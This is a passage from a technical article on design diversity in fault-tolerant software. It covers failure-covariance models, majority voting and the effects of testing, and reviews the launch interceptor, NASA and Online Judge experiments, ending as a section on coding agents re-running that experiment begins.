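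Salako looked at individual pairs among Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. A covariance exists for two finished programs too, although each of them either fails or works on any given demand. Some pairs never failed together, which makes their covariance negative as long as each fails on something. Among the pairs that did fail together at least once, none had a negative covariance. He explains this by writing the covariance in another form:

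Cov = P(both fail) × P(neither fails) − P(only A fails) × P(only B fails)

The covariance between two programs' failures is P(both fail) × P(neither fails) minus the product of the probabilities that each fails alone. For two good programs, P(neither fails) is close to 1 and the product is very small. If each program fails alone on one demand in a thousand, the covariance is positive even if they fail together on only two demands in a million. The same identity holds for the averages over two methods, so negative covariance should be rare even when the methods are very different.

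A positive covariance does not mean that mixing is useless. Littlewood's hardware paper works through an invented record of 20 demands on a system with two components of type A and two of type B. On 16 demands nothing failed. The other four demands produced different patterns of failure, and he treats each pattern as a separate environment, an assumption he calls unrealistic and makes only for illustration. He estimates each type's failure probability in each environment by adding one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, so that two failures in two trials give an estimate of 0.75 instead of certainty. From these estimates he calculates the probability that both components of a 1-out-of-2 system fail:

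| System | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Two components of type A | 0.0906 |
| Two components of type B | 0.0756 |
| One of each | 0.0656 |
| One of each, if failures were independent | 0.0288 |

The mixed system is the most reliable of the three possible systems, but it still fails more than twice as often as it would if its programs failed independently.

If engineers could show that the covariance was zero or negative, the product of the two versions' mean pfds would be a safe upper limit for the average pfd of a pair. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify this for a real system at present, and say that negative correlation may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". But they think it reasonable to expect that two methods will never have exactly the same difficulty function. If so, forced diversity would have some advantage over the Eckhardt–Lee result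 for methods of equal merit.

Hardware engineers have a better chance than software engineers of measuring the covariance. Littlewood points out that they can use failure records from earlier systems, even quite different ones, if the records link each failure to a type of component and an environment. For software, the negative correlation in the error-seeding data was estimated from 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, and Littlewood and colleagues expect that nobody outside an experiment will ever have such a sample.

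## When different methods help and when they make a system worse

A manager may have to assign methods to teams without being able to measure how the methods' difficulties are related. Littlewood and Miller proved that if the methods are of equal merit, the best design for a protection system in which any one channel can shut the plant down uses every method and spreads the versions over them as evenly as possible. With five channels and three methods, A, B and C, two versions from A, two from B and one from C (AABBC) are better than three from A and one from each of the others (AAABC). If there are at least as many methods as channels, each channel should use a different one.

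### What "equal merit" assumes

Under Littlewood's condition, two methods are of equal merit if swapping them does not change the probability that the system fails. For a single version, this means that methods A and B have the same mean probability of failure on demand (pfd). For a pair, two versions built with A (AA) must be as likely to fail as two built with B (BB). For five versions, AAABC must be as likely to fail as BBBAC. The condition takes a different form for each number of versions.

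A short proof shows where the condition enters. On a fixed demand the versions fail independently, so all five versions of AABBC fail with probability θA²θB²θC. Compare that with AAABC and BBBAC:

θA³θBθC + θAθB³θC − 2θA²θB²θC = θAθBθC × (θA − θB)² ≥ 0

For any methods A, B and C, the probability that AABBC fails, averaged over the demand profile, is at most the mean of the probabilities for AAABC and BBBAC. If the methods have equal merit, AAABC and BBBAC are equally likely to fail, so AABBC is at least as good as either.

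Suppose one of three awkward demands, x₁, x₂ or x₃, has occurred, each equally likely. Method A has difficulty 0.6 on x₁ and 0.3 on the other two. Method B has difficulty 0.6 on x₂ and method C has 0.6 on x₃, and both have 0.3 on their other two demands. The methods are of equal merit because they differ only in which demand is hardest.

| Design | Probability that all five versions fail |
|---|---|
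| AAAAA | 0.0275 |
| AAAAB | 0.0154 |
| AAABB | 0.0105 |
| AAABC | 0.0097 |
| AABBC | 0.0081 |

The first version from a different method brings the largest gain, and later changes bring less.

Combining two methods with equal pfds does not always beat using one of them twice, as the earlier example with two awkward demands showed. If the mean pfds are equal, the covariance formula implies that AB is better than AA exactly when Cov(θA, θB) is smaller than Var(θA). Suppose that two demands are equally likely, with difficulties of 0.2 and 0.4 under method A and of 0 and 0.6 under method B. (The numbers in this and the later worked examples are invented.) The covariance is 0.03 and the variance is 0.01, so AB fails with probability 0.12 and AA with probability 0.10.

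Littlewood and colleagues suggest choosing a second method, B, that is as reliable as A on average but works best on the class of demands that A handles worst. If demands fall into two classes, and difficulty is constant within each, the covariance between difficulty under A and difficulty under B is negative, and a system with one version from each method (AB) is more reliable than one with two versions from the same method (AA or BB).

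The allocation theorem applies when a manager knows nothing about how the methods perform on particular demands. Littlewood points out that such knowledge reverses the ranking. If engineers know that a pump must start in severe cold, and that type A copes better with cold than type B, two type A pumps are better than one of each. Likewise, with five channels and a known environment, the best AAABC arrangement, with three components of the most suitable type, beats the best AABBC arrangement.

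### Why majority voting is different

The theorem does not extend to systems that follow a majority. Suppose all failures occur on three rare, equally likely demands, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Every version from method A fails on x₁ and x₂, every version from B on x₂ and x₃, and every version from C on x₁ and x₃. The methods are again of equal merit in the strict sense.

If a system has one version from each method, exactly two of its three versions fail on each of the three demands. A 1-out-of-3 system never fails, because it needs only one working version. A 2-out-of-3 system needs two, so it fails on all three demands. With three versions from method A, it would have failed on only two.

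In both systems, the three versions have six failures in total. In AAA, all three versions fail on x₁ and all three fail on x₂, although two failures on a demand are enough to defeat a majority vote. The mixed system has two failures on each demand, so the majority vote fails on every demand.

Littlewood and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that a majority system can be worse with three methods than with one, and worse with one method than with three copies of a single program. The example produces this ranking if each version fails with probability 0.8 on the demands where it previously always failed. The table gives the chance that the system fails when one of the three demands occurs.

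| Three channels | 2-out-of-3 | 1-out-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one program from A | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Three versions from A | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| One version each from A, B and C | 0.64 | 0 |

Different methods can also help a majority vote. If A failed only on x₁, B only on x₂ and C only on x₃, the vote would hide every failure. The benefit depends on whether the same demand is hard for two of the methods, which a manager seldom knows in advance. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best 2-out-of-3 system without relying on conditions that nobody can check in practice.

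### When one method is better than another

In practice, methods are rarely equally good, so a manager has to weigh the quality of each version against the overlap between them. Littlewood and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. A second method may be very different from the best one and still pair badly with it, or the manager may choose the best method when two inferior ones would have made a better pair.

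Both can happen with four methods and three equally likely demands:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Mean pfd | Two versions from this method both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

Method A is the best on its own. Method B is nearly its opposite, since it does best on x₃, the demand on which A fails most often. The covariance between them is −0.04, so a version from A and a version from B fail together less often than if their failures were independent. But they still fail together with probability 0.08, compared with 0.06 for two versions from A. B is better than A on x₃, but it fails so often on x₁ and x₂ that A's occasional failures there usually become failures of the whole system. A negative covariance therefore doesn't show that the second method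 was a good choice.

Methods C and D are each worse than A, but a version from C and a version from D fail together with probability 0.0033, about one eighteenth of the probability for two versions from A. The only input on which both can fail is x₂, and both usually handle it correctly.

The manager should ask which method's version is least likely to fail on the demands where the first version, built with A, fails. Another version from A fails on 30% of them and a version from B on 40%. This comparison requires each method's mean probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the covariances between methods, which project managers hardly ever have. Littlewood and colleagues add that engineers usually know how often people make mistakes with a method. The effect on reliability also depends on how often the resulting defects cause failures in use.

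The manager could instead spend the whole budget on one version. Littlewood and colleagues leave open which plan gives the better system, but the benefit of further testing falls steeply. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later corrections remove faults that cause failures less and less often. Littlewood and colleagues cite an analysis of problem reports from large IBM systems in which a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

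### When nobody knows which method is better

Managers usually choose methods before they know how well each will work on a project. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) treats diversity as a way to reduce the risk in that choice. It shows that when each method's reliability is uncertain, forcing diversity is more robust in the worst case than only keeping the teams apart.

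For example, suppose the target is a pfd of 0.001, and one method misses it in 2% of projects and the other in 20%, but nobody knows which is which. A 1-out-of-2 system with one version from each method can miss the target only if both versions do. If separate teams build the versions, the risk is therefore at most the product of the two chances, 0.4%.

| Choice of methods | Greatest chance that the system misses its target |
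|---|---|
| Better method for both teams | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
| Worse method for both teams | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| One method each | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 |

A manager who gives both teams the same method gets the best result if it is the better method, but runs ten times the risk of the mixed pair if it is the worse one. If each team picks a method by tossing a coin, the limit averages 0.012, and both teams may still end up with the worse method. Forcing the teams to use different methods gives a limit of 0.004 whichever method is better.

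Average joint failure probabilities follow a similar rule. The mixed pair's probability is at most the geometric mean of the two unmixed pairs' probabilities (the square root of their product), so it is never higher than the larger of the two. In the table of four methods, AB was worse than AA but much better than BB, the pair the manager would have built after choosing B by mistake.

This argument assumes that the manager doesn't know which method is better. If there is good evidence that one method is much better, using the other for variety makes the system less reliable, unless the two methods are different enough to make up for the difference in quality.

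### Teams that share corrections

The results so far assume that neither team's work affects the other's. In real projects, the manager answers questions, corrects the specification and sometimes gives both teams the same test cases. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extend the two-method model to cover these shared influences, whose outcome nobody can predict at the start. Once the outcome of every shared influence is fixed, the two versions again fail independently on a given demand. Averaging over the possible outcomes adds a term:

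P(both fail on x) = θA(x) × θB(x) + covariance due to shared influences

This covariance measures whether the events that make x harder for one team also make it harder for the other. Averaging over the demand profile gives the product of the mean pfds, plus the Littlewood–Miller covariance, plus the average of the new term.

The new term is positive in the earlier case of a misleading clarification sent to both teams, but managers can also make it negative. Salako and Strigini suggest letting the teams choose their own algorithms as long as they choose different ones. In the earlier example of two languages, requiring the teams to use different ones contributes −0.04, which lowers the chance that both fail from 0.09 to 0.05.

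Some things that teams have in common do not add to this term. Programmers who attended similar schools and use the same reference books may share blind spots even if they never communicate. Salako and Strigini count these blind spots as part of the difficulty of a demand, because they affect both teams without linking their work.

Salako and Strigini answer Boeing's objection to isolated teams by pointing out that managers can choose something between complete isolation and no diversity. Suppose the specification is ambiguous about demand x, and each team has a 0.4 chance of writing a program that fails on x. A clarification is correct nine times in ten. A correct one lowers this chance to 0.1, and a wrong one raises it to 0.9.

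| Who receives a clarification | Each version fails on x | Both fail on x |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Both teams, same text | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| One team only | 0.18 and 0.4 | 0.072 |
| Both teams, texts written separately | 0.18 | 0.032 |

Sending the same clarification to both teams makes their versions more alike. When one fails on x, the other now fails 50% of the time instead of 40%. But the pair is much better than without a clarification, because each version has improved so much. Two separately written clarifications are better still, as long as their writers make mistakes independently.

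Sending the text to only one team looks better than sending it to both, but this depends on how reliable the text is. If the text were correct 99 times in 100, the probability that both versions fail would be 0.018 if both teams received it and 0.043 if only one did.

### Testing that makes versions more alike

Testing improves each version but can also make the versions more alike. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Peter Popov and Bev Littlewood treat the set of test cases as another random draw. They first assume that testers notice every failure and that each repair removes every fault that contributed to it without adding new ones.

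Under these assumptions, testing cannot make any demand harder. Fixing a fault also corrects demands the testers didn't try, since one fault usually affects many demands. Testing may reduce the variation in difficulty between demands, but it can also increase it. If testing happened to leave every demand equally difficult, versions built by the same method would fail independently. Popov and Littlewood leave open which kinds of testing reduce the variation.

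Suppose each version fails on a demand x with probability 0.2 before testing, and any set of tests has an even chance of exposing the faults that cause those failures.

| Testing | Each version fails on x | Both fail on x | One fails, given that the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Same set of tests for both versions | 0.1 | 0.02 | 20% |
| A separate set for each version | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% |
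| Both sets on both versions | 0.05 | 0.01 | 20% |

With one shared set, the tests either expose x to both teams or miss it for both, so the pair fails twice as often as with separate sets. Running both sets on both versions takes twice as many test runs, but the pair is then exactly as reliable as with separate sets, even though the versions are more alike. Each version also fails half as often.

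The result is worse if testers have no independent way of knowing the right answer. In back-to-back testing, they run both versions on the same inputs and investigate only when the outputs differ. If both versions give the same wrong answer, they don't notice. With one set of tests in the example, back-to-back testing lowers each version's chance of failing on x from 0.2 to 0.12 but leaves the chance that both fail at 0.04. The repairs fix only faults that the other version would have covered, so a 1-out-of-2 system is no less likely to fail on x.

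### From the average pair to the finished pair

The average pair tells a regulator little about the finished one, and Popov and colleagues argue that the average may not even be the right measure of risk at the planning stage. If a system will fail several times in its life and each failure has a known cost, the mean pfd gives the expected bill. For an aircraft, the question is whether the system will ever fail. If a method produces program i, with pfd qᵢ, with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure in T demands is:

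1 − sum over all i of pᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)^T

Suppose one development process always delivers a system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001. Another delivers a fault-free system 99 times in 100 and a system with a pfd of 0.1 the other time. Both have a mean pfd of 0.001, but the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 demands is 63% for the first process and 1% for the second. A method that slightly worsens the mean pfd may therefore be the safer choice, and for critical systems the chance of delivering an effectively fault-free program may matter more than the mean.

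Once the versions exist, engineers can test them. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) considers a specific pair of versions instead of the average pair. An extended version of that work, with John May and Silke Kuball, uses the versions' failure probabilities on different classes of demand to set upper and lower limits on the pair's probability of failure on demand (pfd). Engineers can use this method without knowing how each version responds to every demand.

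Suppose 90% of demands are slow leaks and 10% are sudden breaks. Version A fails on 0.0001 of the leaks and 0.02 of the breaks, so its pfd is 0.0021. The second channel could be B, which fails on 0.0002 of the leaks and 0.018 of the breaks, or C, which fails on 0.002 of the leaks and 0.0001 of the breaks.

| | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| pfd of the second version | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |
| Product of the two pfds | 0.0000041 | 0.0000038 |
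| Pair's pfd if failures are independent within each class | 0.000036 | 0.00000038 |
| Upper limit on the pair's pfd | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |

Within a class, two versions cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. The last row is the sum of these maxima, weighted by how common each class is. Pairing A with C guarantees at least a twentyfold improvement over A alone, however their failures overlap within each class, while pairing A with B guarantees an improvement of only about a tenth. This difference does not appear in the pfds of B and C, which are almost equal, or in the products of the pfds, which are about the same for the two pairs.

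Littlewood and colleagues treat the third row as the lowest pfd a developer may claim. They expect demands of the same class to pose similar problems to both teams, so the true pfd will probably be higher. For A with B, the product of the pfds is about nine times too low, even on the generous assumption that the programs fail independently within each class.

The upper limit needs no such assumption, but it needs good estimates. Showing with 99% confidence that A fails on no more than 0.0001 of leaks takes about 46,000 leaks without a failure, and showing the same for C takes 46,000 breaks. Testing the pair directly would establish a pfd of 0.0001 with 46,000 random demands, half the combined total. The method is therefore most useful when each version already has a long test record, for example because it is an existing product. Littlewood and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about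 control systems that run continuously and move between operating conditions. Engineers can model each condition separately, but estimating all the failure rates usually takes at least as much effort as testing the whole system.

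## Experiments on programs written by people and by evolutionary search

An ordinary project produces too few versions to test the Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models, so researchers have collected many programs written to one specification. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known collection, 27 programs written by students in graduate and final-year classes. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine.

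### The launch interceptor programs

The task came from an aerospace company and concerns a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. It must also output its intermediate results, so each run produces 241 yes-or-no values. Knight and Leveson counted a run as a failure if the program crashed or if any of the 241 values differed from those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests.

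The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other, though they could consult any book. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, every student received the answer. A program was finished once it passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program was tested on a different set of cases, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

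Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. The average pfd was 0.0007. On 1,255 inputs, however, two or more versions failed together:

| Versions that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

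To test independence, they calculated how many such inputs to expect if each version failed independently at its observed rate. The probability that no version fails is the product of the 27 probabilities of success. Subtracting this and the probability that exactly one fails from 1 gives a probability of about 0.000127 that at least two fail. The expected number of coincident failures in a million inputs was therefore about 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was 100.51 standard deviations above that, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

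The same counts also measure the benefit of redundancy. If k of the 27 versions fail on an input, both versions fail in k(k − 1)/2 of the 351 possible 1-out-of-2 pairs. Summing over the table gives 4,550 pair failures, or about 13 per pair. A similar calculation works for the 2,925 possible 2-out-of-3 systems.

| System | Average failures per million inputs | Average if failures were independent |
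|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 37 | 1.1 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 13 | 0.4 |

The average 2-out-of-3 system was about 19 times as reliable as the average single version, and the average 1-out-of-2 system about 54 times. If the versions had failed independently, these gains would have been about 640-fold and 1,900-fold. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), cites a later paper in which Knight and Leveson put the gain from majority voting among three versions at 20- to 50-fold.

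Individual combinations could do much worse. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those inputs too. A 1-out-of-2 system of these two would have been no better than version 8 alone, although the product of their pfds predicts less than one joint failure in a million inputs. Versions 3 and 20 failed together on 325 inputs, so any majority system that included both would have failed more often than 19 of the 27 individual versions.

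These pairs also show that the overlap extended beyond students who had attended the same classes. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had identified by then involved versions from both universities. This fits the positive correlation that Littlewood and Miller later found in these data.

### Which faults coincided

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults and estimated that about half of them involved two or more programs. The faults that appeared in only one program included ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures. Another typed the wrong index when looking up a coordinate, which caused 1,297 failures.

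The shared faults were mostly subtler. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. If they do, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. Because the rest of their code differed, this mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, but the first also failed on all 37 of those.

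Four programmers made a different mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but limited precision can make them differ in borderline cases. This mistake made each of the four versions fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times, so programs that share a mistake can still seldom fail together.

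Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for the large share of common faults. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes, and when the students listed the parts they had found most difficult, their answers were very similar. Compilers and tests may also catch individual slips more easily than misconceptions that many programmers hold. Experience did not obviously prevent common faults, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version with several faults that also appeared in others.

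Bishop adds another cause, the structure of the task. Suppose that an output is "yes" if any one of several conditions holds. If a program evaluates one condition wrongly, its output is still correct whenever another condition holds. The error shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version. Let P₀ be the probability that the correct output is "no", and suppose two versions make internal errors independently with probabilities a and b. The versions then fail with probabilities of about aP₀ and bP₀, but the probability that both fail is abP₀, which is 1/P₀ times what it would be if the failures were independent. If the correct output is "no" on one input in 50, the versions fail together 50 times as often as they would if they failed independently.

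The launch interceptor specification contains many such "or" combinations. Bishop estimates that they could raise the rate of coincident failure by a factor of ten to a hundred, and the average factor for pairs in the table above is about 36. He therefore suspects that the task was close to a worst case, so other programs may show less overlap than these. Masking of this kind can make some demands harder than others, which is consistent with the Eckhardt–Lee model.

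### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the public criticism of Knight and Leveson's experiment came from Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that N-version programming meant more than having people write programs separately. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process with diversity requirements, rules for isolating the teams and protocols for communicating with them. The critics considered the experiment a casual classroom exercise, with no common development standards and only 200 acceptance tests. Avizienis conjectured that his process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance.

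Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs, and that the 200 cases only checked that a version was fit for the experiment. They also pointed out that their versions were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments at UCLA, where failure rates were available. In one of these experiments, by Kelly, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, though he may have deliberately chosen difficult ones. A study of eight versions by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

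The critics also claimed to have obtained different results. In a later UCLA experiment, six teams each wrote the same program in a different language. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical. Testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults, including another identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that the benefit of voting depends on how often versions fail together, which the researchers had not reported. The cosine and straight-line faults show that counting identical faults is a poor substitute for measuring how often versions fail together.

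The best evidence on this point comes from a third experiment, led by NASA, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program for an aircraft's inertial sensors. The teams used a development method close to the one the critics recommended. A group that included Kelly analysed the results and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, so a more disciplined process did not remove the problem. The size of the gain from using three versions instead of one is less certain. Knight and Leveson's summary of the NASA data gives average failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a thirtyfold improvement, while Bishop cites a statistically unbiased estimate of only fourfold.

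The critics had better evidence for their claim that the development process affects how much diversity helps. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment with stricter communication rules and much more acceptance testing. After the first acceptance test, the average group of three versions was about 13 times as reliable as a single version, or 58 times if the voter could also correct errors as the programs ran. Seven of the twelve versions were fault-free at that stage, and eleven were after a second test. Bishop attributes the better performance largely to better programs, which shared fewer faults.

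Les Hatton later used Knight and Leveson's data to compare several versions with one good version. If the money for two extra versions had gone into improving the first, it would have had to become about 19 times as reliable to match the average 2-out-of-3 system. Picking the best of the 27 versions would have done better still, but all of them had passed their acceptance tests, so nobody could have known which six would never fail. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) conclude that the possible gain from diversity appears to be higher than that from trying to write one highly reliable program, which seems reasonable for the launch interceptor task.

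### Evolved programs and the theorem on design decisions

Knight and Leveson left their programmers free to choose their methods. To test forced diversity, researchers need many programs from each of many methods, which would cost far too much with human programmers. Feldt (1998), in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, therefore used genetic programming, which starts with a pool of programs, tests them, swaps parts between the better ones, deletes the worst and repeats until good programs emerge.

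The programs had to control a system that stops aircraft on a runway with a cable. At every 10 metres of cable, each program set the brake pressure for the next 10. It was supposed to stop the aircraft close to 275 metres, and always before 335, without exceeding force limits for the cable, the aircraft and the pilot.

Feldt defined each method of evolving programs by seven decisions, each with two options. One decision was whether to test programs during the search on 36 evenly spaced combinations of aircraft mass and speed or on 25 random ones, and another was whether to allow "if" statements. One method used the first option for every decision, seven switched one decision to the second option, and 21 switched two, for a total of 29. He evolved 15 programs with each method and ran all 435 on the same 10,000 combinations of mass and speed.

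He wanted to test a theorem of Littlewood and Miller's, that the more decisions two methods differ in, the less likely their versions are to fail together. On average, he found this ordering:

| Decisions on which the two methods differ | Average probability that both versions fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0509 |
| 1 | 0.0482 |
| 2 | 0.0476 |

The differences between the groups are statistically significant but small. Differing in two decisions instead of none lowered the probability of joint failure by about 6%. The theorem is stronger. It requires every combination with more differences to be better than every combination with fewer. Feldt's tables show this ordering in none of the 42 comparisons he made, though his conclusion mentions part of one case.

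The theorem assumes that the decisions don't interact in their effect on failures. This held on average for 74% of the test cases that at least one program failed, and leaving out the other cases did not make the theorem hold. The theorem also assumes that the methods are of equal merit, which was never true. Two versions from the same method failed together with probability 0.0371 under the best method and 0.064 under the worst. The best pair of methods that differed in one decision did slightly worse (0.0379) than the best method paired with itself. In this experiment, choosing a good method mattered much more than making the two methods different.

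Even the 6% may overstate the benefit of diversity. If the figure for a single method comes from squaring a difficulty function estimated from 15 programs, one pairing in fifteen matches a program with itself, so both members of the pair fail on the same inputs. This would inflate the first row of the table but not the others. If the average pfd were 0.1, for instance, correcting for this would lower 0.0509 to about 0.0474 and remove the advantage.

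Feldt's programs were also far less reliable than the ones people wrote. Two of them failed together on about 5% of cases, compared with about one in 77,000 for the launch interceptor programs. He acknowledges that better programs might behave differently, but argues that the theorem should hold however the programs were produced. He also compared only methods that differed in at most two of the seven decisions, so we can conclude little from his results about methods that have almost nothing in common. He still thinks the theorem applies when managers know nothing about the effects of their decisions, because they can then reasonably treat the methods as equally good.

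### Programs from an online competition

Van der Meulen found a much larger supply of programs written by people on the Online Judge, a website that Miguel Revilla runs at the University of Valladolid. The site publishes programming problems, lets anyone submit a solution, and automatically checks whether it is correct. By May 2004 it had received about 2.5 million programs for around 1,500 problems, mostly from people aged 18 to 25. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification.

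For his thesis, Van der Meulen ran each program on a benchmark, usually of 2,500 or 10,000 demands, and recorded every demand on which it failed. He grouped programs that failed on exactly the same demands, since pairing two members of a group brings no benefit. From these records he estimated the difficulty function and calculated the gain from a 1-out-of-2 pair for pools of programs with different average pfds.

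For reliable programs, using a pair of versions instead of one made undetected failure about a hundred times less likely on average. So when one version failed, the other failed with it about one time in a hundred, which is similar to the 1.8% rate for the launch interceptor programs. The gain would have been far larger if the versions had failed independently.

The failures of unreliable programs were close to independent. The Eckhardt–Lee formula, which adds the square of the mean pfd to the variance of the difficulty, suggests why. The squared mean can be the larger term while programs are poor, but it shrinks very quickly as they improve, and the variance then dominates. Testing early drafts can therefore make failures look closer to independent than they will be in the finished programs.

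Van der Meulen also paired programs written in different languages. Mixing C, C++ and Pascal gave a small extra gain. These languages are similar, so the result does not rule out a benefit from less similar ones. However, Bishop's survey of earlier experiments also found that the choice of language had little to do with how often teams shared specification or design faults, although programs in strictly checked languages such as Ada had fewer faults. In the launch interceptor experiment, a strict compiler might have caught the forgotten function result, but the programmers who forgot that an angle of 180 degrees is also a straight line could have made the same mistake in any language.

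Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, also used a large population of programs. They examined diversity-seeking decisions, each of which requires the versions to differ in a particular way, both singly and in combination. Some combinations improved the system's pfd much more than leaving diversity to chance. The gains varied widely between decisions and between programming problems, so a manager cannot assume that a decision which helped on one project will help on the next. They conclude that simple rules such as "the more diversity the better" do not hold, and Feldt's experiment supports this conclusion with quite different programs.

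### Faults that come from the specification

All 27 launch interceptor programmers worked from the same specification, but Knight and Leveson did not attribute the common faults to it. An earlier experiment with the same task had exposed ambiguities in the specification, which they corrected before their students began. Most projects have no earlier trial to expose such ambiguities.

Bishop reviews a German experiment on reactor shutdown with three program versions. Only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but these accounted for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. The tests had removed most of the coding mistakes but few of the specification faults. In a European project called PODS, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. Comparing the programs' outputs revealed no design faults. Every fault came from an omission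 or ambiguity in the requirements, but the teams often interpreted these gaps differently. Five of the faults appeared in only one version, and two appeared in two versions.

Writing several specifications may not stop programs from sharing faults. Kelly and Avizienis used three specification languages, but Knight and Leveson point out that one person wrote all three documents, so that person's misconceptions could appear in each. Bishop adds that separate specifications may not describe exactly the same behaviour. He found more support for using a single specification in a relatively formal notation, which reduced faults caused by gaps and ambiguities.

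Even so, programs with different mistakes can fail on the same inputs, as the NASA programs show. The sensors were mounted on four faces, which each program compared in pairs, making six comparisons. If several comparisons disagreed, the program had to work out which face was faulty. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced what happened when four comparisons disagreed. Five of the 20 versions, from three universities, mishandled this case. One shut down the whole system, one did not allow for a count of four, and another searched for the faulty face in an order that sometimes missed it. Most of the programmers had apparently assumed that the situation would never arise.

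Shared requirements don't always produce positively correlated failures. In a follow-up to PODS, Bishop and colleagues switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Most of the strong positive correlations came from known specification faults. Some pairs almost never caused joint failures, because one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. This negative correlation arises more naturally than the kind researchers create by planting faults, but managers can't plan for it because it depends on an accident of the code.

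### Small programs by inexperienced programmers

The launch interceptor programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and the Online Judge programs are generally shorter. Most of the programmers were students. In a large system, many faults lie in the connections between components, which these experiments hardly test. Knight and Leveson replied that few projects could afford to duplicate a whole large system, and that designers would probably duplicate only the most critical functions, which may be small. Each of their million inputs also stands for an unusual event on the radar, so if one occurs every ten minutes, the inputs represent about twenty years of use.

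Van der Meulen also had no control over who took part in the Online Judge or how they worked. Participants resubmit until the site accepts their program, learning each time only that the answer was wrong, which is not how engineers normally debug. The large sample makes his estimates precise for this population, but they may not hold for a team that writes reactor software.

Two studies that van der Meulen summarises used commercial products. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts ran the same seismic data through nine independently developed Fortran packages and found that the results could differ in the first or second decimal place, and that the differences were not random. Ilir Gashi took reported bugs from four database servers and checked whether each bug also affected the other servers. Very few affected more than one product, and none caused failures in more than two. This suggests that large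 products from different companies may share few faults, but Gashi's sample contains only reported bugs, so it can't be used to estimate a pair's probability of failure on demand.

Knight and Leveson thought that an experiment of this size with professional programmers would be extremely expensive. Language models have since made programs much cheaper to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with creating many implementations of one specification.

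## Experiments on different AI models: generated programs and answers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in June 2026, with AI systems in place of the 27 students. Other researchers have measured how often language models fail together on contest problems and on questions with known answers.

### The launch interceptor task with coding agents

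A coding agent is a system in which a language model writes code, runs it and corrects it. Ron and his co-authors used five: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each agent can run several language models, which gave 23 pairings of agent and model. Every pairing wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 combinations. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a ready-made function for comparing real numbers, but no advice on algorithms.

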